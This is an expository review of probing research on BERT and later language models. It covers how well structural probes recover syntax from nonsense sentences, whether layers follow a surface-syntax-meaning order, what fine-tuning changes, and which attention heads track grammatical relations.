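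"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?" (2021) tests the probe on sentences from the English Web Treebank in which invented words replace real ones. It calls these Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem. The invented words came from a database of one-syllable strings that look like English, filtered by hand for plausibility. Hand-written rules added regular endings, which gave 1,361 different words. A program then replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs wherever it had an invented word of the same grammatical form. For example, *The dogs near the barn bark* might become *The spoffs near the crelt glaip*. The parse tree stays the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should do equally well on both versions.

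Hall Maudslay and Cotterell trained a structural probe and a perceptron parser on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a retrained variant of BERT), and tested both on the Jabberwocky sentences. The parser's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models, but with BERT it was still 20.4 points above a baseline that combined context-free word vectors with BERT's position vectors. Word identity and position can't explain that gap, so much of what the parser recovered must have come from context.

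The structural probe started with a smaller lead over its baselines. The strongest baseline was a "majority tree", which ignores the words and links the positions most often linked in training sentences of the same length. On normal sentences, BERT's distance correlation was only 0.078 higher than the majority tree's. On Jabberwocky sentences, this lead shrank by 53% to 0.037. RoBERTa's lead fell from 0.074 to 0.017, and GPT-2's correlation of 0.580 was slightly below the 0.584 of a left-to-right chain.

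The majority tree does well partly because there are few possible undirected, unlabeled trees for a short sentence. A five-word sentence has only 125, and some are far more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 relation types of Universal Dependencies raises the number to just over a billion. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell also warned that a single average can hide failures on a few difficult links when many others are easy to get right.

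The probe's scores might have dropped even if it had never used meaning, because the invented words were unfamiliar as well as meaningless. They were absent from BERT's training data, and its tokenizer has to cut many of them into pieces. The probe received only the hidden state of a word's first piece, so information about a plural or verb ending in a later piece could reach it only through BERT's attention. The probe had also been trained on the hidden states of real words. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell drew no conclusion about BERT's knowledge of syntax and said that the weakness might lie in the probes. They thought a fair test of BERT would also involve training the probes on Jabberwocky sentences, but they had too few invented words for that.

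### Nonsense made from real words

Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, made real sentences nonsensical without introducing unfamiliar words. Their program replaces a content word with another from the treebank that has the same part of speech, the same relation to the word it depends on, and the same kinds of dependents. For instance, a verb with an object can only be replaced by another verb that takes one. Language-specific rules fix details such as *a* and *an* in English. As intended, the new sentences were much harder for the language models to predict than the originals.

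Arps and colleagues used DepProbe, which extends the structural probe with a second matrix that predicts each word's grammatical relation. It produces directed, labeled trees. They trained it on normal sentences and tested it on both the normal and nonsensical versions. The table shows the percentage of words for which the probe found the correct head (the word on which a given word depends), and how many percentage points this score dropped on the nonsensical sentences. Multilingual GPT (mGPT) is a decoder, so its representation of each word depends only on that word and the ones before it.

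| Language | Multilingual BERT, normal | Points lost | mGPT, normal | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 7.3 | 59.5 | 12.6 |
| English | 74.2 | 3.8 | 58.9 | 5.5 |
| French | 76.0 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 6.2 |
| German | 84.4 | 3.4 | 84.2 | 6.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 3.2 | 75.6 | 5.4 |

With multilingual BERT, the probe kept between 88% and 96% of its accuracy, and Arps and colleagues concluded that the model learns syntax independently of meaning. The probe lost more accuracy with mGPT, which makes sense if context matters more when meaning doesn't help, because a decoder's hidden state for a word contains no information about the words that follow.

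They also tested the base version of RoBERTa and the smallest GPT-2 on the English treebank that Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had used. Both lost 3.6 points, far less than the 15.4-point average for invented words. The two experiments used different probes and model sizes, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But such a large difference suggests that much of the Jabberwocky drop came from the strangeness of the words.

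The milder result may understate the losses. The program often found no suitable replacement, and about 40% of English verbs stayed the same, so some familiar combinations may have survived. Ungrammatical sentences, on the other hand, would make the losses look too large. Native speakers judged 78% of a small English sample and 73% of a small German one to be grammatical. When Arps and colleagues matched words only by part of speech, which produces more ungrammatical sentences, the probe did worse, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to bad grammar instead of missing meaning. Together, the experiments suggest that meaning accounts for only a small part of the probe's success. Many studies still don't control for it, and *Derivational Probing* named it in 2025 as a possible influence on its results for BERT.

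### Sentences in which the nearest noun is wrong

Replacing words leaves the shape of a sentence unchanged, so a probe can still benefit from the fact that linked words tend to be close together. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, using 80,000 sentences generated from templates that varied the distance between subject and verb and the depth of the tree. They trained structural probes and polar probes on ordinary English, using layer 16 of BERT-large and of the decoders Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. Polar probes also encode the type of link between words.

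| Type of sentence | Example |
|---|---|
| Adverbs before the verb | The mouse quickly and silently moves |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves |

The sentences with adverbs isolate the effect of distance, since they contain no second noun that could interfere. A distance of three words between subject and verb cut accuracy on that link by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's, perhaps because learning the types of links made it less dependent on word order.

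In ordinary text, the probes' accuracy also fell as links lay deeper in the tree, and at a depth of 10 it was about the same as that of the raw hidden states without a probe. Even for neighbouring words, such as *fox* and *protects* in the centre-embedded example, adding more levels of embedding around the pair lowered accuracy. Within a single sentence of this type, however, distance mattered more than depth. The probes did better on *fox* and *protects*, the deepest pair, than on *mouse* and *moves*, which are nine words apart.

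The most telling failure needs only one prepositional phrase. One of the test sentences is

*some neighbours by some boys rest*

The subject of *rest* is *neighbours*, and *boys* depends on *neighbours*. The polar probe tended to link *rest* to both nouns. A tree can't contain a loop, so once both nouns are linked to *rest*, the correct link between *boys* and *neighbours* is ruled out. The probe also often missed the link between *by* and *boys*. For sentences with one such phrase, wrong trees outnumbered correct ones. The error was somewhat less common with BERT-large than with the decoders, probably because BERT's hidden states contain information from words on both sides.

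Grammatical number also affected the error. The probe made more mistakes when both nouns had the same number, as they do here, than when only the subject matched the verb. It also made more mistakes when the verb had the wrong form for its subject. In the Stanford NLP Group's four examples, the subject stayed close to the verb even when the verb form was wrong, but this is consistent with linking the verb to both nouns.

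A word's predictability, by contrast, hardly mattered. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, and trained a classifier to predict which true links the polar probe would find. Distance and depth were the most useful predictors, and surprisal had only weak and inconsistent effects. This agrees with the small losses on nonsense made from real words. Overall, the probes were still far more accurate than the raw hidden states and than a baseline that links words by their distance in the sentence.

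One defence of the language model is that three levels of centre embedding are rare in real text, and people struggle with them too. Intervening nouns also cause people to make agreement errors, but Diego-Simón and colleagues consider this resemblance superficial because a single prepositional phrase misled the probe. A stronger defence is that most links in the training text join neighbouring words, so the probe learns to treat closeness as evidence of a link. The bias would then come from the probe's training, not from the language model. A linear probe would also fail if the model encoded syntax in a curved region of its vector space. But the model itself may not represent the tree correctly, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. Diego-Simón and colleagues propose training probes on sentences with many long and deep links, which would help separate them.

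### How much of the tree is left

The evidence still supports a modest version of the original claim. BERT's hidden states contain information about which words are linked, and a linear map can recover much of it. Most of this information remains when the words no longer make sense together. The parser comparison also suggests that the structural probe misses some links that a parser using the same kind of matrix can find.

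The claim about entire trees is much weaker. A 20-word sentence has 19 links, and with the original UUAS of 82.5, the probe would get all of them right in only about 3% of such sentences if errors were independent. Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share is probably higher, but the average score is weak evidence about complete trees. The probe also disproportionately misses long and deep links, for which a tree is most useful because word order is a poor guide. Researchers have not yet shown that the distances in BERT's vector space match the tree for these links, or that a better-trained probe would find that they do.

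## Which layers hold which kind of linguistic information

The structural probe recovered trees best from BERT's middle layers. To find out whether other kinds of linguistic information also have a typical depth, researchers trained probes for many tasks on every layer. They had an order in mind from older language-processing systems, many of which worked as a pipeline. One program tagged each word's part of speech, the next parsed the sentence, and later programs found names, assigned semantic roles and resolved coreference. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported that BERT's layers follow roughly this order. The result became widely accepted, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first looked.

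### Edge probing

Tagging and coreference are very different tasks, so their probe scores are hard to compare. Tenney and colleagues used edge probing, a method from an earlier paper by a larger group that Tenney led, which puts every task into one format. The probe receives one or two spans of a text and has to predict a label. *The flightless bird hid its egg* could supply these examples:

| Task | Span or spans | Correct label |
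|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | *egg* | noun |
| Constituents | *its egg* | noun phrase |
| Dependencies | *hid* and *bird* | subject |
| Semantic roles | *hid* and *The flightless bird* | agent |
| Coreference | *The flightless bird* and *its* | same thing |

The remaining three tasks are to identify the type of a named entity, such as a person or an organisation; the relation between two nouns, such as cause and effect; and semantic proto-roles, which are properties of a participant in an event, such as whether it acted deliberately.

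The probe receives only the hidden states inside the spans, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come through the encoder. Its score is F1, which combines the share of its predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels that it finds. In the dependency task, the probe only has to label a given link, which is easier than the structural probe's task of finding the links.

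### Two measures of depth

Information about a span may be spread over several layers, and a probe trained on one layer at a time would miss part of it. Tenney and colleagues therefore let their probes combine layers. The input for token *i* is a weighted sum of its hidden states,

h_i = c Σ_ℓ s_ℓ h_i^(ℓ)

where ℓ is the number of the layer and c is a learned overall scale. Layer 0 holds the word-piece vectors, which contain no context. The mixing weights s_ℓ come from a softmax. The probe learns one number a_ℓ for each layer, and s_ℓ = exp(a_ℓ) / Σ_m exp(a_m), which makes the weights positive and their sum 1. Each task has its own weights, and training adjusts them together with the rest of the probe.

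The centre of gravity is the average layer number using these weights, Σ_ℓ ℓ · s_ℓ. If an encoder has layers 0, 1 and 2 and the probe gives them weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the centre of gravity is 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1.

Mixing weights show which layers a probe draws on when it has access to all of them. They don't show how many layers it needs to get the answer right. Tenney and colleagues measured this with cumulative scoring, which trains a series of probes. The first has access to layer 0 only, the second to layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the whole network. The gain from layer ℓ, written Δ_ℓ, is the score of the probe that includes this layer minus the score of the one before it. The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

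Σ_ℓ ℓ · Δ_ℓ / Σ_ℓ Δ_ℓ, with both sums starting at layer 1

Suppose the three probes for the small encoder score 80, 90 and 92. The gains are 10 at layer 1 and 2 at layer 2, so the expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 2) / 12, or about 1.17. The 80 points from layer 0 don't count, because the measure is meant to locate the answers that require context.

### The order in BERT-large

Tenney and colleagues found the same progression on both measures in the 24 layers of BERT-large. Parts of speech came first, followed by constituents, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The smaller BERT-base showed the same general order, with each task at about the same relative position in the network.

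For many tasks, the largest gains in score came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early gains to shortcuts, since simple statistics are enough to guess many of the easier cases. The highest weights tended to fall on or just after the last layers that still improved the score. A layer number from this experiment means little unless the measure is named. In one of the test collections, the probe tagged 89% of words correctly from layer 0 alone, so the early position of parts of speech is also based on a minority of words.

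The weights for syntactic tasks were concentrated on a few layers, while information for semantic tasks was generally spread across the network. For relations and proto-roles, the weights were almost uniform, and scores kept improving through nearly all the layers. But for entity types, many cases were solved at layer 1, with small gains long after that. Tenney and colleagues could not tell whether BERT represents semantic information poorly or whether meaning is harder to localise in general.

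The order is an average over many examples, and individual sentences can depart from it. Tenney and colleagues traced the probes' predictions through the layers of BERT-base for a sentence about baseball that begins *he smoked toronto in the playoffs*. In the lower layers, the entity probe labelled *toronto* as a place. After the role probe labelled *toronto* as the thing "smoked", the entity probe's label changed to an organisation, which is correct because the word refers to the team. In another sentence, *china today blacked out a cnn interview*, the probes first labelled *today* as a date and later labelled *china today* as the name of a broadcaster.

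Tenney and colleagues interpret these cases as high-level information correcting low-level decisions. The traces suggest this, but each prediction comes from a separately trained probe. When one probe's prediction changes after another's, that doesn't show that the earlier change caused the later one. The researchers also chose the sentences for their ambiguity.

"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" (Tenney et al., 2019) describes its work as exploratory and limited to one encoder. It recommends combining probes with tests of the model's behaviour, because a probe can miss a pattern that is there and can't show how the model uses the patterns it does find.

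### Surface, syntax and meaning

Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, reached a similar conclusion with a simpler design. They trained classifiers on the CLS vector from each layer of BERT-base, using the ten sentence-level tasks of Conneau and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
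|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Words in the sentence | surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Depth of the tree | syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Topmost constituents | syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Neighbouring words swapped | syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
| Tense | semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
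| Number of the subject | semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Number of the object | semantic | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| Noun or verb replaced at random | semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Coordinated clauses swapped | semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues summarised their results as surface information in the lower layers, syntax in the middle layers and meaning in the upper layers. The table clearly shows the surface scores falling, but the boundary between syntax and meaning is much harder to see. At layer 12, a probe predicted sentence length about 21 points better from an untrained BERT than from the trained model, so training seems to have displaced this information.

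They also trained classifiers to predict whether a hidden verb should be singular or plural, using the hidden state at the verb's position. The test sentences had up to four attractors, which are nouns between the subject and the verb that differ from the subject in number. Layer 8 did best with two attractors or fewer, and layer 9 with three or four. This fits the idea that longer dependencies need more layers, but with four attractors even layer 9 scored only 49, no better than guessing.

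To test how each layer combines words into a sentence vector, Jawahar and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct BERT's vector from context-free word vectors plus a "role" for each word. Roles based on word order fitted best in layers 1 to 4. From layer 5 upwards, roles based on the word's place in a parse tree fitted best, though by a small margin.

In *Open Sesame*, Lin, Tan and Frank (2019) found a change from word order to hierarchical structure at about the same depth. They trained classifiers to pick out the token at a given position in a sentence, from second to ninth, using BERT-base's hidden states. Accuracy was nearly perfect in layers 1 to 3 but dropped sharply for later tokens from layer 4 onward.

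One test for structure used training sentences that fit two rules equally well. In *the cat will sleep*, *will* is both the main clause's auxiliary and the first auxiliary in the sentence. The test sentences separated the two rules, as in *the cat that can meow will sleep*, where *can* comes first but *will* belongs to the main clause. With BERT-base, the classifier chose the main clause's auxiliary almost every time in layers 4 to 11. No training sentence had ruled out picking the first auxiliary, so the structural property must have been easier to read from the vectors than the word's position among the auxiliaries.

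The same design gave worse results for subjects. After training on sentences such as *the bee can sting*, the classifier had to find *bee* in *the queen bee can sting* and *the queen's bee can sting*. BERT-base succeeded on the first type in its later layers, but BERT-large did worse than chance. Lin and colleagues could not explain this difference. Both models failed on the possessives. Lin and colleagues suspected that the token *'s* caused this failure, because it can also be short for *is*, which would make *queen* look like a subject. If so, BERT relies partly on local cues and doesn't represent the structure of the whole sentence in a unified way.

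They also measured how the attention from a verb divides between its subject and a distracting noun. Their score is 0 if all of this attention goes to the subject and 1 if it is split evenly. Average scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across sentence types, so attention favoured the subject only weakly. The preference was stronger in higher layers, where scores were lower.

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, trained linear probes for a wide range of tasks on BERT, ELMo and OpenAI's first GPT. In the LSTM versions of ELMo, the first layer was consistently the most useful. In the transformers, the best layer varied with the task but was usually near the middle, and a weighted mix of layers beat the best single layer on most tasks.

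Liu and colleagues proposed that layers trade off general information against information specific to the training task. They tested this on three versions of ELMo, one of them a transformer, by retraining the output layer to predict words from each layer in turn. Layers that were better for predicting words were worse for the linguistic probes. They did not test BERT because Google had not released the code for training it. If BERT's upper layers behave the same way, semantic information may be there only because it happens to help predict words, and not because a separate stage of the network processes meaning.

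### The case against the pipeline

Niu, Lu and Penn, in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), objected that the earlier studies had judged the order by looking at tables and charts, and they tested it statistically. For the results of Jawahar and colleagues they used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation between a task's best layer and its place in the sequence of surface, syntax and meaning was 0.596, but it fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks. Niu and colleagues also gave each task its own layer, choosing the assignment with the highest combined accuracy, and the correlation then fell from 0.455 to 0.049.

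In the table, the three syntactic tasks peak between layers 6 and 9, and so do four of the five semantic ones. Some peaks are barely higher than the layers around them. Accuracy on tense varies by only 0.3 points from layer 6 to layer 11, so its peak at layer 9 means very little. Some of the semantic labels are also open to dispute. Niu and colleagues agreed with a reviewer that tense and grammatical number arguably belong to syntax.

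For the BERT-large results, Niu and colleagues correlated each measure with the order of the eight tasks in the pipeline. The centre of gravity correlated only weakly with this order (r = 0.319, p = 0.44), but the expected layer correlated very strongly (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005). Niu and colleagues rejected the second result, which appears to support Tenney and colleagues, because of how the expected layer is calculated.

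Layer numbers are ordinal, so they give the order of the layers but not the distance between them. The step from layer 1 to layer 2 may not do as much as the step from layer 19 to layer 20, but an average treats all steps as equal. It also gives more influence to gains at high layers. Suppose a task gains 10 points at layer 1, 2 points at layer 20 and none elsewhere. The expected layer is (1 × 10 + 20 × 2) / 12, or about 4.2, although the task gained nothing at layer 4. The 2 late points add four times as much to the sum as the 10 early ones. Niu and colleagues compared the expected layer to torque, the turning force that grows with distance from the pivot.

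A task whose gains are spread evenly therefore gets a high expected layer even if it doesn't belong to any particular depth. Niu and colleagues found that spread alone could account for much of the order, since the unevenness of a task's gains correlated with its place in the pipeline almost as strongly as the expected layer did (r = −0.869). They also tried a measure without averages, which compares the ranking of layers by gain with their order in the model. Its correlation with the pipeline was somewhat weaker (r = −0.793). The largest gain came at layer 1 in six of the eight tasks and by layer 4 in the other two.

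They concluded that the evidence for a pipeline is inconclusive. It is equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information being present in parallel across all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly.

The objection to averaging is sound, but the weak result for the centre of gravity is less informative than it seems. The order Niu and colleagues tested ends with proto-roles and relations, for which Tenney and colleagues had already reported nearly uniform weights. Uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 give a centre of gravity of 12 for any task, so these two tasks were bound to weaken the correlation. With only eight tasks, the difference between −0.793 and −0.869 is also too small to favour either explanation.

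### Looking across tokens and random seeds

Niu and colleagues then built a probe called GridLoc, which can weight layers differently for each sentence. Within each layer, a small recurrent network processes the hidden states of the whole sentence and gives every token a weight. The weighted average of the hidden states becomes that layer's vector. The probe then weights the layers' vectors, averages them and passes the result to a classifier. Niu and colleagues applied GridLoc to BERT-base on the ten tasks that Jawahar and colleagues had used, training the probe with 20 random seeds, which determine its starting weights, and recording 30 rounds of training for each.

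Syntax and meaning again did not separate by layer. Kendall's tau was 0.503 across all the tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. The preferred layer also varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of more than one layer in six of the ten tasks. For detecting swapped words, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another, so a single training run can be misleading about where information lies.

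Token positions were much more stable. In almost every sentence, the probe favoured the same token in all layers, and that token made linguistic sense. For tense it was the verb or the word piece that carried the ending, for swapped clauses it was the conjunction between them, and for sentence length it was CLS.

The exception was tree depth, where the probe favoured prepositions in low layers (3.2 on average) and nouns in higher ones (7.3), although it had no part-of-speech labels. Niu and colleagues took this as evidence that information from a single level of the pipeline can be found in different layers.

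The stable positions may reflect the tasks more than BERT, since a probe for tense would benefit from using the verb in any encoder. The weights are also learned, like those of Tenney and colleagues, and researchers disagree about how well such weights explain a model's answers. The instability across sentences and seeds is the stronger result, because it affects any study that reports one best layer from one run.

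### Differences within one task

de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, used edge probing on Dutch text with multilingual BERT and BERTje, a BERT model trained only on Dutch. Parts of speech, names, dependencies and coreference appeared in roughly the order known from English. The mixing weights peaked between layers 5 and 9, always earlier in the multilingual model than in BERTje. They declined towards the top, which de Vries and colleagues explained much as Liu and colleagues had. The last layers have to produce specific word pieces, and general categories become less useful there.

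A follow-up analysis of parts of speech used a separate probe for each layer of each model, 26 in all. All the probes correctly tagged the same 85% of the test words, so the analysis focused on the remaining 1,720. Accuracy on closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, rose until about layer 6 and then held steady. Nouns were easy to identify in the early layers, while accuracy on verbs kept improving over more layers. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers.

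Probes tagged some words correctly in the lowest and highest layers but wrongly in between. In BERTje, for example, the probe tagged the adjective *Duitstalig* ("German-speaking") as a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Reporting a single best layer for parts of speech hides this variation, and de Vries and colleagues advised combining several layers when using a frozen model.

### What fine-tuning changes

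People usually fine-tune BERT in practice, continuing to train the whole network on a particular task. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi et al., 2020) compares the original BERT-base with versions fine-tuned on three tasks. In MNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In SQuAD, it finds the passage of a text that answers a question. The third task is dependency parsing.

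Edge probing showed that fine-tuning left most of the linguistic information intact. Across eight probing tasks and three fine-tuned models, the largest loss was 2.9 points of F1, and the largest gain was 4.4 points, for constituents after training on parsing. A network with random weights scored 6 to 41 points below the original BERT.

Merchant and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changed each layer. For 5,000 tokens, they calculated the similarity between every pair of hidden states in the original model and in the fine-tuned one, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means the layer still arranges the tokens in the same way. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the correlation was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original up to layer 7, and the parsing model began to diverge at layer 4 or 5. The changes were larger for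 text from the fine-tuning task than for Wikipedia sentences.

Merchant and colleagues ran two further experiments to test how much of the network each task needs. In the first, they froze the lower layers during fine-tuning, and accuracy on MNLI barely dropped unless they also froze the last two layers. In the second, they removed the upper layers. The first three layers were enough to come close to the full score on MNLI, and the first five on SQuAD, while parsing needed more.

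A pipeline would suggest the reverse, since MNLI is about meaning and parsing is about syntax. Merchant and colleagues attribute the result to most MNLI examples needing only shallow processing, and earlier studies had found that fine-tuned models often rely on shortcuts such as word overlap between the two sentences. The depth a task requires therefore depends on its dataset as well as its linguistic level. Syntax remains intact despite these shortcuts, which also suggests that a fine-tuned model can carry information it doesn't use for its answers.

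### From BERT to newer models

Graichen and colleagues note that earlier reviews place much of the syntactic information in the middle layers of transformer language models. The depth varies between models, however. Linyang He and colleagues, cited in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), found that GPT-2 captures syntactic structure in the first third of its layers.

Li and Subramani probed 25 models, from BERT-base to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in six languages. They tested two properties of single words, lexeme and inflection. A word's lexeme is its dictionary word, so *walk* and *walked* both have the lexeme *walk*. Its inflection is its grammatical form, such as plural or past tense. The table shows the percentage accuracy of linear probes for English.

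| Model and property | Input layer | Halfway | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, lexeme | 85.8 | 66.5 | 50.7 |
| BERT-base, inflection | 93.4 | 97.7 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, lexeme | 86.4 | 79.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, inflection | 91.2 | 97.4 | 96.2 |

In both models, a word's identity becomes harder to recover in deeper layers, while its inflection stays readable throughout. Jawahar and colleagues saw a similar loss of surface information in BERT's upper layers. The steady scores for inflection support Niu and colleagues, because tense and number had counted as semantic properties, which were supposed to be encoded near the top.

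The comparison between lexemes and inflections is less secure. There are far more lexemes than inflections, and rare words cause many of the errors, so the lexeme task may be harder. When Li and Subramani gave each word form a random label instead of its lexeme, the probes on BERT-base came within 14 points of their accuracy on the real lexemes at every depth in their tables, so much of the lexeme score could come from memorising words. Their study did not include parsing, semantic roles or coreference, so it does not show whether newer models follow the order that Tenney and colleagues reported for BERT.

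## Attention heads that follow grammatical relations

Probing each layer shows what the hidden states contain but reveals little about how that information got there. Since information moves between words only through attention, *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) compared the attention weights of all 144 heads in BERT-base with a treebank. Some heads followed a single grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. To find out whether a model needs such heads, other researchers removed heads from trained models or interfered with attention during training.

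### Reading attention as guesses about grammar

An attention map is the table of weights that one head produces for one text, with a row for each token. Clark and colleagues first converted tokens to words. In *The flightless bird hid its egg*, where *flightless* is split into *flight* and *##less*, they would add the weights that *egg* gives to the two pieces, and average the weights that the pieces give to every other word. The weights that each word gives still sum to 1.

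They then treated each row as a guess. The guess is the word with the largest weight, leaving out the word itself, CLS and SEP. Suppose that a head produces this row for *egg*:

| CLS | The | flightless | bird | hid | its | egg | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The guess is *hid*, which is right because *egg* is its object. A head's accuracy on direct objects is the share of objects in the treebank for which it picks the verb. Clark and colleagues also tested the opposite direction, from the verb to the object. The method involves no training, so a head cannot learn the task from the labels, as a probe might. But it only tests words already annotated as objects, so a head could score well without separating objects from other words.

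Word order alone makes many of these guesses easy. An English article usually comes just before its noun, so a head that always attended to the next word would do well on articles. Clark and colleagues therefore compared each head with the best fixed offset, a rule such as "the next word" or "two words to the left". They chose the offset separately for each relation. Five short sentences show how this works for direct objects:

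| Sentence | Object | Position of the verb |
|---|---|---|
| The keeper saw the nest | nest | 2 to the left |
| The flightless bird hid its egg | egg | 2 to the left |
| The bird eats fish | fish | 1 to the left |
| The bird laid a large egg | egg | 3 to the left |
| The keeper found the two broken eggs | eggs | 4 to the left |

Always guessing "two words to the left" is right in two of the five cases (40%), and no other offset is right more than once. A head that found four of the five verbs would score 80%, 40 percentage points above the baseline. In the newspaper text of the Penn Treebank, the same offset also gets 40.0% of direct objects right, while BERT-base's best head gets 86.8%.

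### The specialists in BERT-base

Clark and colleagues named heads by layer and number, so 8-10 is head 10 in layer 8. The table gives their results for some of the relations, in per cent.

| Relation | Example | Best head | Accuracy | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb particle | *gave* **up** | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
| Determiner | **the** *egg* | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object | *hid its* **egg** | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
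| Passive auxiliary | **was** *hidden* | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive | **its** *egg* | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition | *near the* **barn** | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective | **large** *egg* | 4-10 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun before a noun | **bird** *nest* | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| Subject | **bird** *hid* | 8-2 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Particles have the highest accuracy in the table, but this result is one of the less informative ones because a particle nearly always follows its verb directly. The results for direct objects and determiners are much more informative. For subjects, the best head is only 13 points above the baseline, although BERT needs to identify the subject to choose between *hide* and *hides*. Clark and colleagues found no single head that does well on all relations.

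Clark and colleagues scored the possessive relation generously. In *the keeper's nest*, the treebank links *keeper* to *nest*, but they counted head 7-6 as correct for linking *'s* to *nest*. They saw such disagreements as a sign that BERT had learned these patterns from text without copying a human annotation scheme.

Head 5-4 often connects expressions that refer to the same thing. When an expression referred to something already mentioned in the text, the head's largest attention weight fell on a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. By comparison, accuracy was 27% for choosing the nearest earlier expression, 52% for choosing the nearest one with the same main word, and 69% for a system of hand-written rules. Clark and colleagues cut the documents to 128 tokens, so the test left out the most distant pairs.

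### What all the heads contain together

Since each head covers only a few relations, Clark and colleagues trained a classifier on all 144 at once. It estimates the probability that word *j* depends on word *i* as

p(i | j) ∝ exp( Σ_k [ w_k a_k(i, j) + u_k a_k(j, i) ] )

where a_k(i, j) is the weight that word *i* gives to word *j* in head *k*. The classifier learns two numbers per head, w_k and u_k, or 288 in all. Its score is the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the share of words for which it finds the right word to depend on. Unlike UUAS, this requires the correct direction.

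The classifier reached a UAS of 61. A second version, which reached 77, adjusts the weight of each head to the two words, so it can rely on head 8-11 when one of them is *the*. It identifies the words using GloVe, a set of static word vectors, so its score doesn't come from attention alone. A small network given only GloVe vectors and the distance between the words scored 58, so attention accounts for at most about 19 points of the 77. The attention-only classifier scored just 3 points higher than that network, though it was much simpler.

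A control with randomly initialised layers scored 30. The comparison is weak because the second classifier can use word identities only through the attention weights, and in an untrained network those weights probably carry little information about which words are close together.

Clark and colleagues noted that 77 is close to the structural probe's score of about 80, and suggested that BERT's hidden states contain little syntax beyond what is in its attention maps. They acknowledged that the comparison is only rough, since the two probes are trained and scored differently.

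### Specialists, but no parser

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, ran a similar test on the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, each with 384 heads. They used a different English treebank and ignored the direction of the links. They also tested a BERT-large with random weights, which shows how well the best of 384 heads can do by chance.

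| Relation | BERT-large | RoBERTa | Best fixed offset | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct object | 86.4 | 69.3 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Subject | 60.7 | 50.2 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adjective | 84.0 | 79.3 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Adverb | 62.6 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

The random model rules out chance as an explanation for the specialized heads. RoBERTa's lower scores are harder to interpret. RoBERTa outperforms BERT on many language tasks, so a model can evidently do well on them without heads that match single relations as closely as BERT's do.

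Htut and colleagues looked for a head that parses whole sentences. They treated each head's attention map as a network of weighted links and extracted the tree with the largest total weight, starting from the sentence's true root. Even with the root supplied, the best heads' trees were not substantially better than a chain linking each word to its neighbour. Probes had recovered far more structure from the hidden states, and Htut and colleagues concluded that reading attention weights directly may reveal little of the syntactic information such models encode.

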